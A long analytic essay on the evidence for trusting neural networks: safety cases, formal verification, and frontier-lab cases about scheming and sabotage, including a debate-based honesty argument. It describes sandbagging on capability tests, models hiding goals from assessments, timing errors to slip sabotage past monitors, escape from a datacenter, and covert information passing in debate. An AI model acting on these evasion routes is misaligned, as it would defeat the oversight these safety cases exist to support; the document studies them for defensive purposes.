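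When a hospital can sample the new conditions, a local test is usually better evidence than an explanation. When it can't, perhaps because using the model will create those conditions, it needs another reason to expect the old pattern to continue. This may require only a little understanding. In the asthma example, one fact about the model and one about how hospitals treat patients were enough.

### Learning about the world from an opaque network

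Scientists also want to use networks to understand diseases, climates and particles. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that such understanding is limited mainly by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon (link uncertainty), rather than by the model's opacity.

Sullivan begins with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two types of agent occupy a grid, and any agent with more than 70% of its neighbors from the other type moves to the nearest empty space. The grid ends up segregated, although the rule doesn't require any agent to live only among its own type. Schelling used coins on a checkerboard, but a computer program would have been just as informative. To learn why real cities are segregated, researchers needed evidence that people move because of who their neighbors are, and limited evidence came years later.

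Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- One network identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so the link is strong.
- Another, trained on the records of more than 700,000 patients, predicts disease. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, possibly because doctors test for it so routinely that having had the test reveals little. The network may therefore partly track doctors' decisions instead of the causes of disease.
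- A third predicted sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five images of each person, it distinguished a gay man from a straight one in 91% of pairs. The researchers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and styles of photography, which have nothing to do with hormones.

We can learn more from some of these networks than from others, and since they are equally opaque, opacity can't explain the difference. But this doesn't show that opacity is harmless. Growing three plants in equally poor light with different amounts of water may show that water matters, but it can't show that light is unimportant.

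Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart make a similar point about the logic of Sullivan's argument and also reject one of its main analogies. Sullivan notes that a climate scientist can use a program that calculates factorials without knowing which method it uses. Räz and Beisbart reply that the scientist already knows what a factorial is. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about the function an image classifier computes. There are about $10^{236}$ black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the standard collection of handwritten digits has labels for only 70,000 images. If we don't know which features a network uses, we can't tell whether it succeeds for reasons that would explain anything.

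They accept that an opaque network can suggest hypotheses and reveal correlations, which gives a weaker kind of understanding, but they claim that explaining why something happens requires knowing more about the network. This seems right, and it fits Sullivan's examples better than Sullivan allows. In the dating-site study, the evidence that weakened the link was partly about which features the network used.

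Räz and Beisbart hope that better generalization theorems will help to identify networks that avoid misleading correlations. The usual theorems cannot do this, because they cover new cases from the same distribution as the training data. A network that relies on asthma patients receiving urgent care could have a low error and a tight bound as long as they receive it. A theorem would have to cover the distributions in which the correlation no longer holds, and someone would have to specify those distributions.

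Oh and Jin argue that having both a reliable network and a faithful explanation of it would still not establish how the modeled phenomenon works. Even perfect predictions don't show that the network's structure matches the phenomenon's, and a faithful explanation describes the network's structure whether or not it matches.

One reply is to build known causes into the network's design, so that any network that fits the data must share the phenomenon's structure. Oh and Jin answer that the structure then comes from the designer's assumption, not from the network's reliability. Their argument shows that researchers need an additional premise, but not that they can't find one. If similar networks usually recovered the right mechanism in systems scientists already understood, that would be some evidence that they do so in new ones.

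Opacity matters much less when scientists have a separate way to check a result. In Eamon Duede's main example, mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were related to an algebraic quantity called its signature, so they trained a network to predict the signature from those properties. It was right about 78% of the time, which suggested that a relationship existed. They then found that three of the properties contributed most to the network's accuracy and used them to form a conjecture, which they corrected after finding counterexamples. They proved the corrected version, and the proof's validity does not depend on the network's accuracy.

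Duede concludes that a network's opacity is a problem mainly when people treat its output as a finding, not when they use it to decide what to investigate. The same distinction applies to mammograms. A radiologist can check the scans that a network marks for examination, but if the network dismisses scans that nobody will read, its output is the final decision. Even a network used only for suggestions can mislead people, since nobody investigates the leads it omits.

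### What theorems contribute to each view

For a reliabilist, a formal guarantee is more evidence that a process is dependable. The mammogram certificate is a track record with its uncertainty quantified, so it applies only to patients like those in the sample. Unlike a track record, a verification proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. The proofs about collision avoidance hold for every combination of positions, headings and speeds in the specified region. They would still apply to new patterns of air traffic unless aircraft left that region or the real system stopped matching the model.

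If trust requires understanding, a theorem helps only when it identifies what the good behavior depends on. A proof that works through thousands of cases may explain as little as the proof of the four-color theorem. The calculation for benign interpolation is more useful, since it shows that the linear model could fit noisy labels safely only because its 10,000 irrelevant inputs were so small.

Anyone who follows this calculation can predict what would make the model fail. If the irrelevant inputs became ten times larger in use, perhaps because someone changed the units of measurement, the squared error they add would grow a hundredfold, from about 0.01 to about 1, which is as bad as always predicting zero. A generalization bound computed before the change would not account for this, because it assumes that the inputs keep the same distribution.

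## How a safety case uses evidence, and where theorems enter

Anyone deciding whether to use a network will probably have several kinds of evidence, such as a test record, a proof about one property and a partial understanding of how the network works. Engineers in dangerous industries combine such evidence in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They also cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one standard graphical notation.

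A modern safety case is a tree. The top is a claim about the whole system, such as "this drone will not hit another aircraft". Sub-claims support it, and the evidence sits at the bottom, which may include test results, inspection records and proofs. The argument is the reasoning that connects each level to the one above. Whoever writes it has to explain, for example, why a thousand test flights without a collision are a good guide to flights over a different city.

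A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a recorded near miss. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, test flights made only in good weather provide little evidence about flying in storms.

### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose that the sub-claims in a safety case should guarantee the claim above them wherever possible. In most existing cases, the sub-claims only make it likely. Suppose a company has dealt with engine failure, sensor failure and bad weather, and concludes that its drone is safe. This follows only if there are no other serious hazards, so the company has to add that as a "side claim" and find evidence for it. A finished case then has the form of a proof, although its premises are plausible rather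 than certain. The advantage is that every doubt has to be about a stated claim.

Evidence also has to discriminate between a claim and its negation. Let $p$ be the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $q$ the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. One measure of the evidence's weight is

$$\frac{p-q}{p+q}$$

This is 1 if the evidence could appear only when the claim is true, and 0 if it is equally likely either way.

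Suppose the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and the evidence is that it failed every test of that ability. If a model without the ability would fail them all, say, 95% of the time, and a model with it only 20% of the time, the weight of the evidence is 0.65. But a capable model might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If that raised the capable model's chance of failing from 20% to 90%, the weight would drop to 0.03, even though the test results are the same. A machine-checked proof has a weight close to 1 as evidence for its theorem, because a good checker almost never accepts a proof of a false statement.

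Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend putting numbers on these probabilities. They think asking the question and answering "low", "medium" or "high" gives much of the benefit. In their example, the evidence for a test procedure is that it worked well on the previous version of a system. Asking whether the requirements have changed since then reveals that they have, so the evidence is worthless for the new version unless more is known about the changes.

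Bloomfield and Rushby would accept a safety case if its builders have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts will always remain, but someone must examine them and consciously accept them as residual risks. To find more doubts, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing a counter-case, which is a safety case for the opposite conclusion. This is a sensible defense against the bias of people who want their system approved, but nobody can be sure that every doubt has been found. A reviewer of the Go program KataGo would probably not have listed the ring attack before someone found it.

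There is also no agreed way to turn the results into a level of confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one method that measures the share of known defeaters the builders have resolved. A team that found two defeaters and resolved both would score higher than a team that found 50 and resolved 48, even though the second team may have looked much harder. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can capture confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the "calculus of confidence" a research topic and allows an assessor to simply judge confidence "adequate".

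*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a case about cyberattacks, which includes the claim that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day. There was a defeater, or reason for doubt, against the evidence for this claim, and the paper had to assume that the remaining doubt was minor to continue the exercise. It also found that the method sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough, so the people who build and approve a case have to choose one.

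### Where a theorem sits

Suppose a company wants to put one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks on a drone. A verifier has proved that the network never reports a clear path for any input in a region $X$, which covers aircraft that are straight ahead and approaching. That proof supports one sub-claim, and each linking premise is another:

- Top claim: in service, the network never reports a clear path when another aircraft is on course to hit the drone.
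  - Theorem: for every input in $X$, the network's output is something other than "clear". Evidence: the verifier's proof.
  - The real system meets the assumptions: the drone runs the same network, and rounding doesn't change its advice. Evidence: a comparison of the files, and a proof with a margin larger than any rounding error.
  - The property is the one that matters: whenever another aircraft is on course to hit the drone, the true positions, headings and speeds lie in $X$. Evidence: an analysis of how collisions happen.
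  - Use stays within scope: the sensors give the network those positions, headings and speeds accurately. Evidence: flight tests.

If all four sub-claims are true, the top claim must be true, so the argument meets Bloomfield and Rushby's standard. The argument also makes it easy to spot a mistake, which is that $X$ doesn't include situations where an aircraft hits the drone from the side. This omission is a rebutting defeater for the claim that the property is the one that matters, and a better proof about $X$ wouldn't remove it. The company could prove the property for a larger region, or limit the top claim to head-on encounters and deal with the others separately.

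### The arithmetic of confidence

Suppose the company repairs this mistake, the proof is certain, and the company is 90% sure of each linking premise. If the premises are independent, the chance that all three are true is

$$1\times0.9\times0.9\times0.9=0.729$$

This argument therefore gives the top claim about 73% support. That is a lower limit on how confident the company should be, because the network might give good advice even if a premise were false.

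If the company had been only 99% sure of the proof, the support would have been 72.2%, so being certain of it added less than one percentage point. Raising a single linking premise from 90% to 99% would add more than seven percentage points. A company that can fund only one improvement should probably choose sensor testing.

The premises may not be independent. One careless engineer might have written both the sensor software and the code that runs the network, so that if one is faulty the other probably is too. This kind of dependence raises the total support. With each of the three premises at 90%, the support is highest, at 90%, if they can only be true or false together. It is lowest, at 70%, if no two can fail at once, because their chances of failure then add up to 30%.

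Dependence is a much bigger problem when the company relies on one line of evidence in case another fails. Suppose simulated flights give the top claim a second line of support, of 80%. If the two lines are independent, the chance that both fail is $0.271\times0.2$, or about 5%, so the combined support is about 95%. But if both lines assume that the sensors are accurate, which is 90% likely, and are otherwise independent, the combined support is only 88%. Adding more simulations would never raise it above 90%, because inaccurate sensors would undermine them all.

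### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

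*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account by 卜, details the guidelines' three technical safeguards. Developers should check training data and graders for flaws that could teach a model to misbehave, contain the model in a secure sandbox, and monitor it for known kinds of misbehavior. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. A colleague who did not help write the safety case looks for flaws in its argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run.

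The dissent report is a search for defeaters, and the automatic pause is there because a premise can become false during a run. As 卜 describes them, the guidelines rely on tests, security engineering and the judgment of managers, and don't require proofs. Formal results could still contribute. A sandbox is ordinary software, so developers could verify parts of it, as others have verified the seL4 microkernel. Statistics could also give an upper bound on how often a monitor misses misbehavior. If the monitor caught all of 300 independent test examples, the rule of three would put that bound at about 1%, but only for misbehavior that resembles the examples.

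Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, is closer to a completed case. It considers whether Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, might sabotage the organizations that use it, for example by tampering with safety research. Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible" and makes four claims:

1. Any model that Anthropic trains by its current methods in the near future is relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across situations.
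2. Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals in Claude Opus 4.6.
3. The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment.
4. The model has a limited ability to reason in ways people can't see and to carry out complex plans, which makes ambitious harm very difficult when safeguards are in place.

Anthropic supports these claims with tests, experience and judgment, and none of the claims depends on a theorem. To support the claim about its training methods, it notes that people had used earlier models widely without seeing warning signs. It also had Claude Opus 4.5 score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how strongly it might encourage power-seeking. No environment scored above 18, apart from a few where the grader failed to run. When researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, small changes to the normal training process did not readily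 produce consistent or subtle misalignment.

Anthropic writes that none of its first three claims would be enough alone. The claim about the assessment depends on the claim about hiding, since finding no problems is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden them. The claim about training methods adds separate support, but it isn't fully independent. If Claude Opus 4.5 had hidden goals, its clean record would be misleading, and the scores it gave the environments used to train its successor might be too.

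The report also includes evidence against its conclusions. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and it did this significantly better than earlier models. Anthropic found this concerning but judged that it did not seriously weaken the other conclusions. Another test, not designed to measure alignment, found mildly concerning behavior that Anthropic had not expected from the alignment assessment. Anthropic also says that it cannot rule out rare misbehavior in situations it hasn't tested, so it relies on monitoring and security to limit the harm.

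### DeepMind's case and an outside review

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as having two branches. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it both had situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and its circumstances, and could act covertly as well as the most skilled humans. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these capabilities.

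If a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm by scheming, and this model lacks one of them, then it can't cause severe harm that way. That inference is the only formal part, and it is elementary logic. The first claim depends on published arguments and on judgment about threats, and the second depends on tests.

If harm requires both abilities, the argument holds as long as the model lacks at least one. Someone who is 90% sure that the model lacks each ability, and treats the two as independent, can be 99% sure that it lacks at least one. But a model that was sandbagging could fail both sets of tests for the same reason, so the right level of confidence might be close to 90%. If that person is also only 90% sure that harm requires both abilities, independently of the test results, their confidence in the argument falls to between 81% and 89%.

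Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed this case using Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond clarifying the top claim at the start and inviting comments on a draft. The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then examined its scope and logic, worked out ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three counter-cases.

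Many of their concerns were about what the top claim meant. The case did not define "severe harm", so they used their own definition, which included any single incident with losses above $1 billion. They could not tell whether the "AI model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case also listed no conditions under which it would expire, although DeepMind would be working to improve some of the abilities the model was supposed to lack.

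The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, though Knight Capital is a weak one because its loss is below the reviewers' threshold. A misaligned model with similar access could make one harmful change that looked like an honest mistake.

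The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about how the model performed on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use. They did not publish numerical weights, because the items of evidence overlapped and the probabilities were too subjective. The two people who did the weighing valued the exercise for making them think but did not find its outputs directly useful.

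One counter-case is that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging and that tests of outward behavior cannot alone justify such a high-stakes decision. Another is that human oversight may fail when a system produces more work than people can check. The last is that testing a finished product is not enough without evidence about the organization and processes that made it.

The review is persuasive about the gaps, but it applied the standards for a deployment decision to a paper that, the reviewers acknowledge, may have been only research. Some of the missing documents may have existed inside the company. The reviewers also praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses, which allowed them to criticize it in such detail.

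### A critique from safety engineers, and a defense

In a March 2026 paper, Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. Many AI safety cases are instead arguments that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong.

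AI researchers often justify safety cases by citing their record in aviation and nuclear power. If they leave out the practices behind that record, it is no longer good evidence that safety cases will work for AI. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

Feakins and colleagues also give examples of weak technique. One published safety case claims that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks and cites evidence, but omits the argument that should connect the evidence to the claim. Others consider only catastrophic harm, sometimes defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The researchers ask whether a misspecified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level. They would have developers list hazards, try to eliminate them, reduce the risk from those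 that remain, and record who accepted the remaining risk.

Their main criticism fits DeepMind's case better than the other two. Anthropic includes its training methods in its argument, and OpenAI's later guidelines require a case before training starts or continues. The critics also expect formal methods to struggle with large general-purpose networks, partly because of long-standing doubts about their practicality for ordinary software. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries have since weakened those doubts, but verifiers still can't establish much about the behavior of a large language model.

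In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed. It aimed to map uncertainties and open problems, and did not expect the sketches to justify high confidence. AISI argued that a detailed sketch is easier to inspect for holes than a general argument, even if some of the details are guesses. The DeepMind review supports this, since its reviewers found faults in specific claims.

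This is a good defense of a sketch as research, but it doesn't justify a company's use of an equally incomplete case to decide whether to release a model. It also doesn't address the complaint that safety work should begin with the design. AISI expects full cases to combine experiments, conceptual arguments, mathematics, attacks by outside testers and evidence about the organization. It planned to collaborate on guaranteed safe AI, and its researchers later sketched a case for models trained through debate, in which theorems have a larger role.

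## A worked case: an argument for honesty from debate training

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research. One copy of the model advises the staff. Another works in an offline datacenter. It spends about 12 hours on each assignment and sends back something like a research paper, and then the staff reset the datacenter. The paper's main concern is that the model might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results that people can't recognize as false.

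To prevent this, the company trains the model to be honest, which here means giving correct answers. The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has made the model good at a debate game.
2. A model that is good at the game gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the model is in use, because training continues.
4. The company's arrangements can tolerate that many errors.

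The central evidence for these claims is theory about where training leads.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI players argue, a judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The judge is a person or a model that imitates one.

Suppose one player writes a large piece of software and the other claims that one of its functions returns a wrong value. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single step. Their disagreement may narrow to which version of a library is installed, which the judge can check without understanding the rest of the code. Proponents of debate training hope that lying is a losing strategy because an opponent can always lead the judge to the lie.

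If the players are perfect and have unlimited computing power, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Real players have limits, and Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes how a dishonest player can exploit them with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither player can find.

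For example, let $N$ be the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that $N$ is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest player says that $N$ is prime, divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges, and claims that each contains no factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which. The dishonest player then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ranges, and the opponent guesses again. Over six rounds, the opponent has a one in a million chance of guessing correctly every time.

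### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that an honest player doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover answers the question and splits the argument for its answer into subclaims. An estimator assigns each subclaim a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim to debate next and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover gains a reward proportional to the size of the error if it is right about the direction, and loses by the same rule if it is wrong. Human judgment settles the last subclaim.

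In the example, the estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. Suppose the prover picks a range at random and claims that 90% is too low, and the judge could check the range at once. The prover would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 otherwise, so on average it would gain nothing. The estimator doesn't need to locate the flaw, because the prover can't locate it either.

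This defense requires the prover and the estimator to have similar abilities. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the two should have the same knowledge, as two copies of one model would, and that the guarantee fails if the prover is much stronger.

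To win, an honest prover must also be able to correctly answer every subclaim that could come up, and its argument must be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$.

Suppose an argument has nine true subclaims. If the conclusion needs all nine, as in a chain of deductions, any one of nine errors could break it, so $\rho=9$. If it needs only a majority, breaking it takes at least five errors. The average number of errors is at most $9\varepsilon$, so the probability of five or more is at most $9\varepsilon/5$, and $\rho=1.8$.

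The main theorem compares the prover's average payoff when it is honest and when it is not. If the debate goes $d$ levels deep, an honest prover with a stable argument can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on nearly every question, whatever the estimator does. For every strategy the prover might use, some estimator limits its average payoff to

$$\frac{P(\text{the prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta$$

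where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. A prover that often lies therefore earns less than an honest one. With $d=5$, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is about 1/34 for majority arguments but only 1/531,441 for chains of deductions. Training would need a huge number of debates to detect a difference that small.

The upper limit on the payoff doesn't require stability. A prover with an unstable argument tends to lose even if the argument is correct, so instability makes the method less useful but doesn't reward lying.

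Buhl and colleagues wrote before the protocol was published and assumed a suitable proof would follow. The first published version of the main theorem had an error caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed it, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

### Reaching the equilibrium

Being good at the game means training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither player could gain much by switching to any other policy. Buhl and colleagues divide this into three claims, that such an equilibrium exists for players with realistic computing power, that training has converged, and that it has converged to the global equilibrium.

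The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues supports the claim that a suitable estimator exists, but it allows the estimator a great deal of computing power. The upper limit on that power grows in proportion to $2^{3q}/\eta^2$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims. With nine subclaims, the first factor is about 134 million. To guarantee 95% correct answers in the majority example, $1/\eta^2$ must be about 12 million. A practical estimator might need far less computing power. However, the proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly comparing its probabilities with the true answers, which nobody has. As with universal approximation, we know that a suitable network exists but not that training will find it.

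Developers can check whether training has settled by testing whether more of it still raises the players' rewards. Showing that the players have reached the global equilibrium is much harder. Buhl and colleagues cite a proof that equilibria are easy to compute for games small enough to write out as a table, but they acknowledge that debate between language models is not such a game. They also have no good evidence that training won't stop at a poor local solution. In addition, a model may never try the behavior that training would reward, in which case training can't reinforce it. They call the lack of a guarantee against this a major gap.

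In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried the protocol on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and a stronger model judged the debates. For the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did not clearly improve either.

Guan and Hou conclude that gradient-based training may be unable to learn an equilibrium with good incentives, and they call the problem structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiment is too weak to establish that. The smallest prover received at most 20 updates and barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. A model that can't yet break an argument into parts is weak evidence of how skilled players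 would behave, and Guan and Hou list model size and shallow debates among their limitations. The result is still a good reason not to assume that an equilibrium theorem comes with a working training method.

### From winning to being right

A second theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers approximate equilibria in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds. In every such equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with probability above $1-5\varepsilon$ if its arguments are provable and stable on all but a fraction $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ of questions.

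To guarantee 95% correct answers in the majority example, each of these conditions can fail on only about one question in 3,400. Training must also get close enough to equilibrium that neither player could gain more than about 0.0003 by changing strategy, when the largest reward in a round is 1.

The theorem also treats human judgment as the truth. Buhl and colleagues deal with this by imagining an enormous process that explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every endpoint. Debate is a shortcut to the result of that process, and someone has to argue separately that the result would be true. They see several ways it might be false. A prover could use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one endpoint wouldn't notice. Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which experiment is promising, may be hard to defend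 by deduction. They leave the evidence box in their diagram blank for the claim that the answers would stay true despite small errors in the process.

Judges can also be consistently wrong. In the discussion with Brown-Cohen and Irving, Charlie Steiner imagined judges who always find claims with negative sentiment improbable. The prover writes the subclaims, so it could force the estimator to either disagree with the judge or contradict itself. Irving replied that such a bias can corrupt even the full process that debate abbreviates, and that better protocols might withstand some kinds of error.

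In the discussion of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Wei Dai raised a related concern that debates may lead judges to questions unlike any they have considered before. Irving broadly agreed and suggested a protocol that reports uncertainty when the questions become too unfamiliar, though this would limit what people could use the model for.

The most important objection to the protocol itself came from Beth Barnes, who helped identify the problem of obfuscated arguments. Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions into parts. The original challenge was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones when both are long and delicate, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. Irving agreed, and both want more experiments with human judges.

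How much this matters depends on how many useful arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that stable arguments exist when a conclusion has enough independent pieces of evidence, as an empirical finding might. But a mathematical proof usually fails if any step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical subclaims with machine-checked proofs in Lean and leaving less precise ones to debate.

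### Continued training and regret bounds

A model that was honest when training ended may be asked different questions, or behave differently, once it is in use. The proposed remedy is for the company to assess every answer and action through debate and regularly retrain the model on the results.

The theory behind this comes from online learning, in which a learner makes decisions one after another and adjusts as it goes. Its regret is the total amount by which it does worse than some standard, here an aligned model. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, lets the AI make $T$ decisions, each of which can cost at most $v$, with a delay of $k$ decisions before training on a decision takes effect. The goal is to keep regret to order

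$$vk\sqrt{T}$$

Suppose each error counts as a loss of 1, and both $k$ and the constant hidden by "order" are 1. The bound then allows up to 1,000 errors in a million decisions, an average of 0.1%, and up to 10,000 in 100 million, an average of 0.01%. Delay weakens the bound. If $k$ is 1,000, the limit for a million decisions is a million errors, which is vacuous because the model could be wrong every time. The average limit doesn't fall to 1% until the model has made ten billion decisions.

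Gradient descent has a bound of this form when the loss is convex and the training objective is perfect. For neural networks, Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect something similar, and debate isn't a perfect objective. To account for a model that still errs in a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases at equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues add a term of order $v\varepsilon'T$ to the bound. With $\varepsilon'=0.1\%$, this term allows 100,000 errors in 100 million rounds, ten times as many as the square-root term allows, and the bound on the average never falls below 0.1%.

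### The error budget

A regret bound doesn't specify when the errors happen. A thousand errors in a million rounds could be spread evenly, one in every thousand rounds, or they could all come on one afternoon after months of perfect behavior.

In a low-stakes setting, the timing of errors hardly matters. If each error spoils one small experiment, the company loses 1,000 experiments out of a million. If serious harm would take 5,000 bad actions, a limit of 1,000 rules it out during those million rounds, however the model times them. The limit reaches 5,000 after 25 million rounds, so the company also has to prevent errors from accumulating, which is one purpose of resetting the datacenter.

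The bound is almost useless in a high-stakes setting, where one error is enough to cause a disaster. If a single bad action would let the model escape from the datacenter, a limit of 1,000 errors does not rule out an escape.

Buhl and colleagues argue that their imagined company is in a low-stakes setting. To sabotage a paper, the model would have to take many bad actions within one assignment and get the paper past several debates about whether it is true. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each of five independent debates, its chance of passing all five would be one in 100,000. But a paper that exploited a fixed bias in the judge might pass all five.

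They then propose to calculate how many bad actions to expect from the error rate. Suppose an assignment involves 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes 100 bad actions. The model would then average ten errors per assignment, and if errors occur independently, the chance of 100 in one assignment is less than $10^{-60}$. But a model that could choose when to err might behave perfectly in nine assignments and take 100 bad actions in the tenth. It would have sabotaged one assignment in ten with the same 0.1% error rate.

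The calculation is therefore sound only if the error rate stays low within every assignment. The regret bound doesn't guarantee this, since it allows 1,000 errors in a million actions, and 100 of them could fall in one assignment. Retraining may not help, because the remaining errors could be those that debate fails to detect. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error has the worst possible result, which is suitably cautious about how bad each error is but doesn't establish how the errors are distributed across assignments.

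Learning theory's error rates are also averages, so they can mislead in the same way. Suppose one question in a thousand is important. A model with an error rate of 0.1% will get nearly all of the important questions right if its errors are random, but it could get every one of them wrong if it can recognize them.

### When one mistake is enough

Buhl and colleagues think the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be in low-stakes settings. In high-stakes settings, their claims about continued training and tolerable errors both fail, because nobody can retrain a model after a disaster that can't be undone. One of their ideas is to have the model propose many candidate actions and to train it on those before it carries any out.

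Theorists have begun to study learning with irreversible mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most algorithms with regret bounds essentially try every kind of behavior, which is unacceptable if some mistakes are catastrophic. The paper measures performance by multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round instead of adding up losses. If each round carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it for a million rounds is about 37%.

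The learner in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) may ask a mentor for help a limited number of times and can apply what it learns to similar situations. The paper proves that, under these conditions and standard assumptions from online learning, both regret and requests for help can grow more slowly than the number of rounds, even when some mistakes are permanent. This is an advance on the usual bounds, but it requires a mentor who knows what to do, and debate is meant for questions on which people may not know the answer.

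### Honest answers and other aims

Correct answers may also not be enough for safety. Holland, Zhu and Xue point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that many arguments can support the same correct verdict, so a player can choose among them to serve another purpose, such as influencing what the judge believes about a different subject.

The analysis covers an earlier debate protocol, in which the prover reports probabilities and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. By shifting its reports slightly, a prover can convey information about a hidden matter without hurting its chance of winning. The amount in each round is tiny, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The judge can limit this strategy by looking for persistent deviations across rounds, but that takes more work. Because the result concerns a mathematical model of debate, it shows that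 a prover can have this freedom even when the verdicts are correct, but not that language models use it.

In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael rejected the broader argument that truthfulness would solve alignment by letting people ask a model what to do. Buhl and colleagues likewise list the step from honest answers to aligned actions as an open problem.

They say the argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better techniques before relying on it. They hope to combine it with tests of behavior and evidence from inside the model, so that the overall case could still hold if one argument is flawed. They are optimistic about the research, but they add in the online version of the sketch that they aren't confident anyone can fill the holes.
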